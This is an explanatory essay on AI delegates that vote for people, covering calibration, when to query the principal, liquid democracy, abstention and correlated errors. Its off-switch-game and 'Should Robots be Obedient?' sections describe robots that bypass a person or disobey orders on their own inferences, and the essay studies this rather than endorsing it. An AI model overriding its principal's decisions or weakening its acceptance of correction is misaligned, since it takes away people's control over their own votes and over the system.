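Before fine-tuning, the model was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Subtracting 20 points from its confidence in every prediction would remove the overconfidence on average, but it wouldn't help the delegate decide which questions to ask. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter version was less accurate but better calibrated, so a more accurate delegate isn't necessarily better at judging when to ask.

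Fine-tuning fixed most of this, which is encouraging for familiar issues. But it required more than 57,000 reactions from other users of the same site, and no equivalent data exists for a measure that is new to everyone. People also give likes more casually than votes. Another problem is that designers can't always see a model's probabilities. Schwager and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 69% of the time without fine-tuning, but Google's standard interface doesn't show its probabilities.

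The confidence a delegate states in words may be a poor guide to whether its vote is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that confidence was largely unrelated to accuracy, and that models gave more credence to an answer when it was their own than when the user had supplied it. Designers could try presenting the predicted vote to the model as somebody else's suggestion and asking how likely it is to be right, though nobody seems to have tested this on votes. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that researchers commonly conclude that raw confidence needs explicit correction.

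Even a rough estimate of confidence can be useful. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built digital twins of 88 paid survey respondents. Each person answered 25 questions about themselves and completed three opinion surveys, and GPT-4o then predicted their answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. If the model was more than 75% confident, its answer was submitted automatically; otherwise, the person had to answer.

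The twins answered 51% of the questions and passed back the rest. Their average error was 0.97 points on the answers they gave and 1.22 points overall, which implies about 1.48 points on the questions they passed back. The twins did pass back the harder questions, but their confident answers were still off by about a point, which can be the difference between mild support and no opinion, and people still had to answer about half the questions themselves. The test questions also covered the same topics as the earlier surveys, such as immigration and crime, so the twins would probably pass back more questions, or make more mistakes, on new topics.

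### Whether language models ask when they should

A delegate may be uncertain and still not ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. One likely reason is how developers train and test them. *When and What to Ask* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give a model a complete question and score only its final answer, so a model gets no credit for asking.

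Models also differ in whether they tend to ask too much or too little. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks, let an AI agent question a simulated user, and had a second model judge the questions. In trials where the agent asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38%, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all models, the share of trials with too few questions rose from 26% to 48% when the task failed. This doesn't prove that missing questions caused the failures, because harder tasks could produce both.

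If voting delegates behave the same way, how often a delegate consults its principal would depend partly on which company's model it runs on, and might change when the company updates the model. A designer can avoid some of this by having software decide when to ask, rather than leaving it to the model's conversational habits. The software would collect the model's probability for each vote, apply the inequality, and instruct the model to ask whenever the inequality holds. Good calibration would then matter even more, because the delegate would ask only when its stated probability satisfied the inequality.

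Asking about a task is also easier than asking about a vote. A principal who has never thought about delivery robots can't simply report her opinion of them, the way a user who left the shoe size out of her order can report her size. A model that had learned to ask whenever information was missing would probably ask the principal anyway.

### Wording and deadlines

The wording of a query affects the answer, as with the parent asked about a social media ban. A principal who gives opposite answers to two fair wordings has a low $q$, whichever wording the delegate uses. On an important issue, the delegate could ask both ways. If the principal's answers match, the delegate has a reason to trust them. If they conflict, she needs to hear the arguments before she can give a useful answer.

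The delegate should also ask about the measure on the ballot, not just the idea behind it. Schneier and Sanders note that popular ideas can fail at the ballot because the wording of the proposal is slightly off. A principal might like the idea of charging delivery robots but object to a clause that lets companies pass the charge on. If the delegate asks only about the idea, she will say yes, and it will cast a vote she would regret. Combining several points in one question, the most common fault *LHAW* found in agents' questions, also causes problems. If she says no to "Should the city charge delivery robots and spend the money on footpaths?", the delegate learns how to vote on this measure but not which half she disliked, so the answer is less useful for later votes.

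If the delegate reveals its prediction first, as in "I plan to vote yes, is that all right?", its principal can answer quickly, but a busy person may agree without thinking. Her agreement would then make the delegate look more accurate than it is. When Chan and colleagues checked their twins, they avoided this by getting people's own answers before showing them the prediction. A delegate could do the same for its random checks and save the quicker question for routine votes.

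Then there is the chance that she doesn't reply before the poll closes. If she replies in time with probability $r$, the delegate should ask when

$$r(q-p)L > c,$$

provided that the interruption costs her just as much when she ignores it. In the earlier example with $p = 0.7$ and $q = 1$, the benefit falls from 3 to 1.5 if she replies half the time, and the query no longer justifies its cost of 2. If ignoring a message costs her nothing, $r$ multiplies both sides and the original rule still holds.

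Asking early gives the principal more time to reply, but she answers before hearing the campaign, and the proposal may still change. For a public ballot, the delegate could send its questions together when the voter guide comes out and ask again only if something important changes. An online organisation that votes within days of a proposal leaves much less time for this. Either way, the principal should decide in advance what happens if she doesn't reply. The delegate could vote according to its prediction of her choice, but it shouldn't record her silence as agreement, because that would corrupt both her profile and the delegate's estimate of its own accuracy.

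### Deferring to someone who can be wrong

The AI safety paper *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a similar choice, between acting and letting a person intervene. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give her the chance to stop it. The action is worth $U$ to her, where $U$ may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0.

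Suppose the action is casting a yes vote, and the delegate believes it is worth 10 to its principal with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Voting at once is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$ on average. If the delegate waits, and she always makes the right decision, she allows the vote when it is worth 10 and blocks it when it is worth −10. Waiting is then worth 7, so the delegate gains 3 by deferring. In general, the gain from deferring to someone who always decides correctly is

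$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

The first term is the advantage of waiting over switching off, and the second is the advantage of waiting over acting at once. Neither can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to bypass the person. If it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her, it has a reason to wait.

The result assumes that the robot is uncertain about the principal's preferences and that she is good at choosing in line with them. If she makes the right decision only 85% of the time, waiting is worth 5.5, and the gain from waiting falls to 1.5. If the delegate is also 90% sure of the vote, acting at once is worth 8 and waiting only 7.5, so it should go ahead without her. In this example the gain from deferring is always $(q-p)L$, where $q$ is the probability that she decides correctly, $p$ is the delegate's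 confidence in the vote, and $L = 10$. The off-switch game therefore gives the same answer as the query rule when questions are free.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the case where the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that she allows an action worth $U$, so $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly her decision responds to what is good for her. $P(C)$ is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she decides at random, like a principal with no view, $\pi'(U)$ is zero, so the first term is zero and the robot gains nothing by deferring. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of belief and human error.

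An overconfident robot has too small a $\sigma$, which weakens its reason to accept correction. Making it artificially unsure would lead it to defer on everything, so it would be of little use. The model is limited to a single decision, and it treats the person's intervention as the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A voting delegate also has her profile, and could find reasons there to vote without asking her.

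Once the principal has answered, the delegate has to decide whether to follow her answer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that acts on what it infers the person wants from all her orders so far. If the person is sometimes wrong about what serves her own preferences, the best version of the second robot does better on average. Suppose a principal gives the answer that fits her values 85% of the time. If three measures raise the same issue, the majority of her three answers is right 94% of the time, so a delegate that followed the majority would be right more often than one that obeyed her latest answer.

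This result holds only if the robot's model includes everything she cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed some of those considerations from the model in simulations, the robot could do worse than if it had always obeyed. It also disobeyed more than it should have, because it mistook orders it couldn't explain for errors. Adding irrelevant considerations did much less harm.

One proposed test for whether a robot's model is missing considerations has the robot obey for a trial period and check each order against the model. If the model includes every relevant consideration, the robot should nearly always find some set of priorities that makes any single order the best choice. If it often can't, it should keep obeying. In simulations, a robot with missing considerations did better with this test, and one with a complete model lost nothing in the long run.

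Suppose a delegate knows that its principal likes lower taxes and more transparency, but she says no to a measure that offers both. No weighting of those two preferences can explain her answer, so the delegate has probably missed something, such as a family business that the measure would hurt. The delegate's model of her is most likely to be incomplete on unforeseen issues that raise new considerations, so it should obey her on those issues even if her answer looks like a mistake.

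The delegate has another reason to obey, apart from accuracy. When the principal answers a query about a specific measure, she is telling the delegate how to cast her vote, and the vote is hers even if she uses it badly. If the delegate thinks she has made a mistake, it could point out the conflict with her earlier answers once, but should then do what she says.

### Correcting a vote afterwards

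The delegate could also act first and let the principal correct it. The debating website Habermolt relies mainly on this approach. An agent there stays out of a debate if it judges that its memory contains too little about its user, and it interviews her about the topic only if she directs it to that debate. Unless she does, whether she is represented depends on the agent's confidence in what it knows about her.

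Mistakes are easier to correct on Habermolt than in most votes. A user can edit or withdraw her agent's opinion, or ask the agent to rewrite it, and the site then recalculates the group's result. Debates have no automatic closing time, so a late correction still counts.

A language model chooses the action that heads the weekly email by comparing the agent's unreviewed actions with the agent's memory of the user and scoring them for risk. This is a sensible way to use a little of the user's attention, but the check relies on the same memory as the agent, so it can miss the same problems. An opinion that repeats an error in the memory will look safe, and if the memory contains nothing relevant, the language model has little to compare the opinion with.

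Because so few users revise their opinions, Low and colleagues suggest reminding them more often, prompting them while they are already on the site, and alerting them directly when an action looks especially risky. An alert sent before the agent acted would be a query to the user.

Low and colleagues also point out that the site can't tell whether a user who revises an opinion is correcting her agent or has changed her mind. A voting delegate would need to know which, because a correction shows that its prediction was wrong and that it should ask more often, while a change of mind means only that the profile needs updating. The delegate could find out with one extra tap, by offering separate buttons for "you got this wrong" and "I've changed my mind."

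Asking beforehand is better for a vote that can't be changed, since it gets that vote right. The one advantage of correction afterwards is that the principal can catch mistakes the delegate was confident about and would never have asked about. But she has to review the votes, and there are more to review as the delegate casts more. A sensible design would have the delegate ask about uncertain votes and show her a random sample of the confident ones while the poll is still open.

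### When queries can replace a fixed profile

Suppose a ballot has 40 issues and the delegate's estimates of $p$ are accurate. A wrong vote counts as a loss of 10, and a quick query counts as a loss of 2.

| Type of issue | Number | $p$ | $q$ | Benefit of a query | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instance of a familiar question | 25 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.3 | no |
| Familiar considerations in conflict | 10 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 2.5 | yes |
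| Considerations she has never weighed | 5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.5 | no |

If the delegate never asks its principal a question, it gets about 33.5 of the 40 votes right on average. If it asks her ten, it gets 36 right. Here, her answers provide information that a fixed profile can't, because nobody could have recorded in advance how she would resolve conflicts between her values on measures that didn't yet exist. She has to consider ten questions instead of forty, and her answers may help the delegate on later ballots.

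This works only if she can answer reliably in a minute or two and the delegate knows which ten issues to ask about. These are fairly demanding conditions. A delegate calibrated like the untuned model in Schwager's experiment would miss many of the right issues and ask about others unnecessarily. If it passed back as large a share as the survey twins did, she would have to answer about 20 questions, and with enough questions delegating might save her no effort over filling in the ballot herself.

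For the last five issues, a quick query hardly helps. A briefing that raised $q$ to 0.9 would be worth 3.5 on each, so it makes sense only if it takes her less than twice the effort of a quick question. A few paragraphs might be enough for a robot delivery charge, but probably not for a question such as how much say future generations should have. For that, she would need to read the arguments and perhaps talk to other people before her answer meant much. The delegate would then no longer be saving her the work of voting, though it could still tell her which five of the forty measures need her time.

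## Deferring to other people, or abstaining

Suppose an AI delegate's guess at its principal's vote has a 55% chance of being right, and her own quick answer would have a 60% chance. The difference is too small to justify asking her. The delegate could cast its guess, copy the vote of someone she trusts or of her elected representative, or abstain.

### Following someone the principal has named

A principal might tell her delegate to follow the farmers' union on water and her sister on schools. She can name these proxies when she sets up her profile, before anyone knows what the proposals will be. Unlike the proxies in the earlier models, they don't need to advertise a full list of positions in advance.

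Let $m$ be the chance that the proxy's vote matches the principal's considered view. If the delegate's own guess is right with probability $p$ and a wrong vote does harm $L$, following the proxy instead of guessing prevents $(m-p)L$ of harm on average. With $m = 0.7$, $p = 0.55$ and $L = 10$, that is 1.5, and the principal spends no time on it. A proxy who shares her values and has studied the proposal may match her considered view more often than her own quick answer would.

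The delegate can estimate $m$ from past issues on which it knows both positions, but the estimate is rough. If the union and the principal agreed on 14 of 20 issues, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The principal also had a view on those issues, so they may be a poor guide to one she has never considered.

### Representatives who vote by default

Abramowitz and Mattei (2024), in *Flexible representative democracy*, propose a system in which voters elect a set of representatives. On every issue, each voter's single vote is split equally among them unless she moves it to the ones she prefers, so she doesn't have to name anyone. Representatives can't pass votes on. If nobody moves a vote, the system works like an ordinary parliament, and if everyone moves theirs to a representative who agrees with them, it gives the same result as a referendum.

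Suppose 100 voters have five representatives, and each vote is split equally among them by default, so each representative starts with a weight of 20. Sixty voters want a measure to pass, but only two representatives support it, so it is losing by 60 to 40. A supporter who moves her whole vote to one of those two adds 0.6 of a vote to the yes side, because the other 0.4 was already there. If 17 supporters do this and no opponents move theirs, the measure passes by 50.2 to 49.8.

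In Abramowitz and Mattei's simulations, 501 voters chose 21 representatives from 60 candidates. Under the better election rules, most representatives agreed with most voters on 70% to 80% of issues when there were few issues, and on about 60% when there were many. But on every issue, at least one representative sided with the majority of voters, so voters could in principle have corrected every mistake by moving their votes. That result depends heavily on the simulated opinions being coin tosses, which meant that all 21 representatives almost never agreed. Real representatives often follow party lines, and if they all oppose something most voters want, moving votes among them can't help.

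Abramowitz and Mattei also found that giving representatives different weights did little good if the weights stayed the same on all issues. Voters have to choose issue by issue, which is a lot of work, and an AI delegate could do it for them. But a delegate that doesn't know what its principal wants can't tell which representative to choose, so it would leave the default in place. The effect of the default depends on how divided the representatives are. If 21 of them split 11 to 10, the principal's vote adds a net 1/21 to the winning side, which is almost the same as abstaining. If they split 20 to 1, it adds 19/21.

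On an ordinary ballot, a delegate could imitate this default by copying the position of the representative its principal voted for. This can produce votes she disagrees with, even if she chose her representative sensibly. In Abramowitz and Mattei's version of Anscombe's paradox, seven of 11 voters prefer a candidate who opposes the majority on all 11 issues. If those seven voters' delegates copied the candidate, each would vote against its principal's views on four or five issues.

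### Liquid democracy and the concentration of votes

Liquid democracy lets a voter pass her vote on any issue to another voter, who can pass it on along with any others received. The German Pirate Party used it from 2010, and one member, a linguistics professor, collected so many votes that his "vote was like a decree", according to Der Spiegel.

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, in *Liquid Democracy*, asked whether passing votes to better-informed people leads to better decisions. In their model, one of two options is correct, and each voter has her own probability of choosing it. She passes her vote only to someone she knows whose probability is higher than hers by at least a fixed margin. A delegation rule is local if her choice depends only on the people she knows and which of them clear that margin. The gain from a rule $M$ on a network $G$ is

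$$\text{gain}(M,G) = P^M(G) - P^D(G),$$

where $P^M$ is the chance that the group decides correctly under the rule and $P^D$ is the chance under direct voting. A good rule should meet two requirements:

- **Positive gain:** for every large enough number of voters, there is some network on which the gain is at least a fixed positive amount.
- **Do no harm:** as the number of voters grows, the largest possible loss on any network shrinks to zero.

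No local rule meets both requirements. Kahng and colleagues explain why with a star-shaped network, in which everyone knows the person at the centre and nobody else. The person at the centre is right 80% of the time and everyone else two-thirds of the time. With 101 voters, a direct vote gives the correct answer more than 99.9% of the time, because individual mistakes rarely add up to a majority. If everyone passes their vote to the centre, the group is right only 80% of the time. A local rule can't prevent this, because no voter can see that the others have all chosen the same person. Kahng and colleagues designed a central system that meets both requirements, under mild assumptions, by capping the number of votes any one person can receive.

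Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, argue that such harm is unlikely in practice. In their model, any voter can delegate to any other, with probabilities that depend on both voters' competence. Delegation does no appreciable harm if, with high probability, the largest number of votes held by one person grows more slowly than the electorate, and if the average competence behind each vote rises by at least a fixed amount. Both conditions hold, for example, when less competent voters are more likely to delegate, even if they choose their proxies at random.

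They tested this in six experiments with 168 people, in groups whose members already had social ties. For each topic, participants chose whether to answer factual questions themselves or delegate their votes to someone else in the group. They later answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare liquid democracy with direct voting on the same people. Less competent participants delegated more often, and more competent ones received more votes. Groups were more likely to reach the right answer under liquid democracy than under direct voting.

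Other experiments are less favorable to delegation. In *Liquid Democracy: Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, Campbell, Casella and colleagues compared groups whose members could delegate to better-informed participants with groups whose members could abstain. They warn that even when everyone knows who the experts are, voters should delegate sparingly, because each delegation removes an independent source of information. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, delegation did worse in experiments than either abstention or having everyone vote.

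Delegation can do harm even when no one collects too many votes. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, study voters who delegate before some public news arrives, such as a security audit of a blockchain project. Suppose the audit is equally likely to be sound or misleading. Ordinary voters ignore it and are right 60% of the time. Experts rely on it, so they are right 95% of the time if it is sound and 35% if it is misleading, which averages 65%. When thousands of ordinary voters vote directly, the majority is almost always right. But if they spread their votes among hundreds of experts, the majority is almost always wrong whenever the audit misleads. The safest remedy Gilbert and colleagues offer is for voters to delegate only to people who are more reliable than they are whatever the news, though there may be few such people.

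### When there is no correct answer

These results assume that one option is correct for everybody. On many ballot measures, voters want different things, so the same proxy can be right for one voter and wrong for another. If 60 of 100 voters want a yes and all 100 follow the same proxy, at most 60 get the vote they wanted, however well informed the proxy is. Kahng's theorem doesn't apply directly to such measures, because voters don't share a single ranking of who is more competent.

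Concentrating votes in one proxy is still dangerous. Independent mistakes partly cancel out, but every follower repeats a proxy's mistake. The original model also still applies to voters who share a goal, such as cheaper housing, and disagree only about which measure would achieve it.

Long chains are riskier when votes express preferences than in Kahng's model, where every link leads to someone more likely to be right, because each link can move the vote further from what the principal wants. Suppose each person agrees with the next on 80% of issues, and their disagreements are independent. The principal then agrees with the second person in the chain on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, of issues, with the third on 61%, and with the fourth on 56%. A delegate should therefore check who will cast the vote at the end of the chain.

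Theoretical results on whether delegation serves preferences well are mixed. *Liquid Democracy* describes a model in which each voter has a hidden "type" that she knows imperfectly and wants her vote to express. In that model, *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2018) shows that average accuracy in the worst equilibrium can be up to 50 percentage points higher or lower than with direct voting. Kahng and colleagues also cite more encouraging work by Cohensius and others, in which voters who would otherwise abstain pass their votes to the active voter closest to them. Under some conditions, this brings the outcome closer to what the whole electorate wants than counting only the active voters would.

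### Three sensible proxies and one inconsistent ballot

A principal who names different proxies for logically connected issues can end up with an inconsistent ballot. Christoff and Grossi (2017) analyse this problem in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*.

Suppose a city asks voters whether to build a rail line (P), whether to build a stadium (Q), and whether to build both ("P and Q"). A consistent voter says yes to the third question exactly when she says yes to both of the first two. The principal delegates P to Ana, Q to Carl, and "P and Q" to Ben.

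| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **yes** | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | **no** |
| Carl | no | **yes** | no |
| Principal's ballot | yes | yes | no |

Each proxy's ballot is consistent, but the principal's supports each project and rejects building both. Following the majority of the three proxies on each question would not help, because it gives the same answers. Christoff and Grossi (2018) use these three ballots in *Liquid Democracy* to illustrate the discursive dilemma, in which consistent individuals produce an inconsistent majority. The problem need not be rare. If the proxies decided on P and Q by tossing coins, the principal's split ballot would be inconsistent three times in eight.

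One of Christoff and Grossi's remedies is to copy a proxy's vote only if the ballot stays consistent. Software can check this easily, but the order of copying then matters. If the delegate copies Ana on P and Carl on Q first, it has to overrule Ben, but if it copies Ana and Ben first, it has to overrule Carl. Handing all three questions to one person is simpler. The same applies when the principal's preferences, rather than logic, connect the questions, as with the voter who wanted the stadium only if the rail line went ahead.

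Chains of delegation can also form a circle. If Ana passes her vote to Ben, Ben to Carl, and Carl back to Ana, nobody casts any of their votes, and anyone who delegated to them loses theirs too. Christoff and Grossi suggest that voters name a proxy and also submit their own opinion. If a circle forms, the majority opinion within it decides how those votes count.

### When abstaining is better than guessing

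If a right vote gains the principal $g$ compared with abstaining, and a wrong one loses her $\ell$, the delegate should vote when

$$pg - (1-p)\ell > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

When $g$ and $\ell$ are equal, voting is better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above 0.5. If both are 5 and $p$ is 0.55, a vote is worth 0.5 on average. Since $p$ is never below 0.5 on a yes-or-no issue, a delegate following this rule would almost never abstain. But its estimate of $p$ has to be accurate, and a delegate that falls back on the model's own views could be right less than half the time for a principal who disagrees with them.

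The threshold rises if she minds a wrong vote in her name more than she values a right one. $p$ must be above 67% if she minds it twice as much, and above 75% if she minds it three times as much.

A delegate should vote against a measure that would probably benefit its principal if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose the delegate thinks there is a 60% chance that a measure would benefit her by 5 and a 40% chance that it would harm her by 10. On average, the measure would harm her by 1, so the delegate should vote no. In a simple majority vote, high stakes alone don't justify abstaining, because if a measure would harm her on average, voting no is better for her than abstaining.

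Shared errors give delegates a reason to abstain. Suppose 1,000 informed voters support a measure by 520 to 480, and another 100 principals would support it too, but their delegates are each only 55% likely to vote for it. If the delegates' errors are independent, they add about 55 yes votes and 45 no votes, and the measure still passes. If they are all right or all wrong together, there is a 45% chance that they add 100 no votes and the measure fails by 580 to 520. It would have passed if they had all abstained. One delegate's abstention would rarely change the result, so the designer has to set a rule on abstaining for all of them.

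When a measure needs a quorum, or minimum turnout, abstaining can change the result. Suppose a measure needs 500 votes to be valid, and 499 people have voted, 300 for and 199 against. If the last voter votes no, the measure passes by 300 to 200. If she doesn't vote, it fails. A delegate that is sure its principal opposes the measure should therefore not cast a ballot here. Where a measure needs yes votes from a fixed share of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a no. Some organisations count a recorded abstention towards the quorum and others don't, so the delegate has to check the rules before it treats abstaining as the cautious choice.

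### An order of fallbacks for one proposal

*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes a ballot on which a voter ranks proxies and adds her own vote, which counts only if the proxies abstain, fail to vote or delegate in a circle. An AI delegate could use a similar list, with more checks.

Suppose a city votes on whether to appoint a guardian for future generations, who could delay any council decision for a year. The principal has never thought about the idea. Her list of whom to defer to has her sister first, then a local environmental group, then her council member.

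| Step | What the delegate finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Check her limits | She hasn't ruled out votes on this subject. | Continues |
| Consider a query | With $p = 0.55$, $q = 0.60$ and $L = 10$, asking is worth 0.5 and costs 2. | Doesn't ask, but tells her she can vote herself |
| Try her sister | The sister has passed her vote to a colleague the principal doesn't know. | Moves on |
| Try the environmental group | It recommends yes and has agreed with her on 14 of 20 past issues. | Provisionally votes yes |
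| Check linked issues | A second measure would pay for the guardian's office, and the delegate can't predict her view on that either. | Follows the group on both |
| Check the counting rules | The vote needs a 40% turnout, and a yes vote can't hurt the measure. | Casts the vote and tells her why |

None of the 20 past issues concerned the council's powers, so the delegate might lower its estimate of $m$ from 70% to 65%, which is still better than its own guess.

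If the group had made no recommendation, the delegate would have turned to her council member, who has agreed with her on only 11 of the 20 issues, or 55%, which is no better than the delegate's guess. Suppose she has said that she minds a wrong guess by software twice as much as she values a right one. The delegate should then vote only if its choice is at least 67% likely to be right, so here it should abstain. It should record an abstention that counts towards turnout if the rules allow, because with turnout near 40%, a blank ballot could help defeat the measure.

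The delegate shouldn't add the yes vote to her profile as her own opinion. If it did, it would later count that vote as evidence that she agrees with the environmental group. Its estimate of $m$ would then rise each time it followed the group, even though she had said nothing.

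## What happens when many AI delegates vote at once

When one AI delegate makes a mistake, its principal loses her vote, but the result almost never changes. When thousands of delegates make mistakes, whether they change the result depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether the mistakes favour one side.

### When mistakes cancel out

Suppose 52% of voters support a measure, everyone votes through a delegate, and the delegates misread 20% of supporters and 20% of opponents. The yes votes come from four-fifths of the supporters and one-fifth of the opponents, which gives 0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.2, or 51.2%. The measure still passes, even though one vote in five is wrong.

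If the delegates still misread 20% of supporters but only 10% of opponents, they make fewer mistakes than before, yet the measure gets 46.4% of the vote and fails.

In general, if true support is $s$, and the delegates misread a share $a$ of supporters and a share $b$ of opponents, the yes vote is

$$s(1-a) + (1-s)b.$$

When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the winning side's lead shrinks but never changes hands, as long as the delegates are right more than half the time. When they differ, the measure passes only if its true support is above

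$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - b}{1-a-b}.$$

With true support at 52%, three sets of delegates give these results:

| Supporters misread | Opponents misread | All votes that are wrong | Yes vote | True support needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 51.2% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 15.2% | 46.4% | 57.1% |
| 4% | 0% | 2.1% | 49.9% | 52.1% |

The last row could arise if 4% of delegates had too little information about their principals and defaulted to the model's answer, which was no. Opponents' votes would still be recorded correctly, because the default matches their view. Nearly 98% of all votes would be right, but the measure would still fail, and an overall accuracy score would not reveal the problem.

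Even when delegates misread both sides at the same rate, their mistakes cancel reliably only in a large electorate. In an organisation of 1,000 members, delegates that misread 20% of each side would defeat the measure by chance about 18% of the time. With 10,000 members, that falls to about 0.1%.

These figures assume that each delegate's mistakes are independent of the others', which is doubtful if many of them run on the same model. Suppose that when one delegate wrongly leans towards yes on a measure, the others become very slightly more likely to lean the same way, so that their votes have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.01 once we allow for what their principals want. Then $n$ delegates average out their mistakes only as well as

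$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For a million delegates, that is about 100. The yes vote would typically land about four points above or below 51.2%, and the measure would fail nearly four times in ten.

### AI votes for people who stay away

When many people don't vote, even imperfect delegates might bring the result closer to what everyone wants. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested this idea on ballots from 363 elections. The data came from the US national elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 and from City Idea, a 2023 campaign in which residents of the Swiss town of Aarau chose local projects to fund from a public budget.

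The researchers gave six language models a description of each voter and had them fill in that voter's ballot. The models included GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama3-8B, all now old. The descriptions covered traits such as age, education and politics, and in Aarau they also covered the kinds of project the voter favoured. A neural network that predicted ballots from the same traits served as a benchmark.

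The researchers scored each AI ballot by comparing the options two at a time and counting how often it agreed with the human ballot. The ballots agreed 84.5% of the time in the US elections, where each voter chose between two options. Agreement dropped to 28% in a survey that Aarau residents filled in before the campaign's vote, and to less than 6% in the vote itself, which had many more projects. The neural network did slightly better than the language models.

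The winning projects were much more alike than the ballots, but how much more depended on the counting rule. The usual rule funds the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. City Idea instead used the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and lets each voter's share pay only for projects she voted for.

Suppose 100 residents have $100,000 to spend. The usual rule funds projects in order of votes, so an $80,000 sports hall with 60 votes comes first and leaves little for anything else. If delegates misread a few of its supporters, the hall might fall behind another large project, and most of the budget would go elsewhere. Under equal shares, each resident controls $1,000. The hall's supporters can't afford it, but 30 residents who want a $10,000 playground can pay for it, even if their delegates misread half of them. Cheap projects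 need so few supporters that many mistakes don't change the outcome. In the experiment, AI and human outcomes agreed 69.9% of the time on average under equal shares and another proportional method, Phragmén's rule, which Majumdar and colleagues report is 31.6% higher than under the usual rule.

They then simulated low turnout in Aarau. They used survey answers to identify voters who seemed likely to stay away because of weak digital skills, little interest in politics or distrust of institutions. They removed these voters' ballots, recounted, and then added AI votes in their place. The group with little interest in politics had 126 of the 252 voters. Under equal shares, AI votes for 94 of them restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement than AI votes for voters chosen at random. The advantage was about 40% for voters with weak digital skills and 25% for those who distrusted institutions.

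The 50% figure compares two groups of AI votes. It doesn't mean that AI votes restored half of the full-turnout result. The advantage over randomly chosen voters averaged 0.71 of a project under equal shares and 0.47 under the usual rule. The gain was still useful, because AI votes for likely abstainers mostly brought back projects that had wrongly lost, while AI votes for random voters mostly removed projects that had wrongly won.

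Part of the resilience also comes from equal shares itself, with or without AI. When 80% of Aarau's voters were missing, the method still funded 84% of the original winners. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that comparing equal shares directly with the usual rule is risky because equal shares funds more projects. When they compared equal numbers of winners, the proportional methods still had an advantage, but a smaller one.

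A bigger problem is that the "absent" voters had all voted. They had also answered surveys about the projects they liked, and the AI ballots depended on this information more than any other. Removing it reduced agreement between human and AI ballots by 18.1%, compared with 3.5% for removing the voters' political interests. Someone who ignores the ballot will probably ignore the survey too, so her delegate would know much less about her preferences. Majumdar and colleagues don't recommend replacing abstainers with AI. They see a case for temporarily helping people who want to vote but face obstacles, but not for voting on behalf of people who abstain on purpose.

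### Absent voters in repeated elections

When the same members of a committee or online organisation vote repeatedly, a fair system might let minorities win some of the time. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies counting rules that try to do this by tracking who won before. In each round, voters mark every option they approve of, and one option wins.

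One such rule, Perpetual Consensus, gives every voter a weight of 1 at the start. After each round all weights rise by 1, but the voters who backed the winner share a deduction equal to the size of the electorate. Suppose six of ten members always want option A and four always want B:

| Round | Total weight for A | Total weight for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | B |
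| 3 | 8 | 2 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | B |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | A |

After round 5, everyone's weight is back at 1 and the cycle repeats. The majority wins 60% of the rounds and the minority 40%, in proportion to their sizes, whereas the minority would never win under ordinary majority voting.

Shah and colleagues measure fairness in three main ways:

- A **dry spell** is the number of rounds in a row that a voter goes without a result she approves of. In the example, the minority never waits more than two rounds.
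- **Quota compliance** measures how often voters have won about as many rounds as they should have. In each round, a voter's quota grows by the largest share of the electorate that approves of some option she also approves of. For a member of the minority above, it grows by 0.4 a round, so she should have about four wins after ten rounds.
- The **Gini influence coefficient** measures inequality. Each win gives a voter influence of 1 divided by the number of people who approved of the winning option, and the coefficient is 0 if everyone ends up with the same total. It is 0 in the example after five rounds, and would be 0.4 under majority voting.

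Absences upset this balance. If two of the four minority members stop voting, the other two cast a quarter of the votes, and a rule that counts only the votes cast would tend to give the minority a quarter of the wins.

Each absent voter in the study got a delegate that voted only on her behalf. The delegate used preference learning methods to infer what she wanted from her choices in earlier rounds. The researchers tested Perpetual Consensus, two other rules that track past results, and a rule that picks the option with the most approvals. Absences made dry spells longer, influence less equal and quota compliance worse. With delegates, the fairness measures typically did not differ significantly from those with full turnout.

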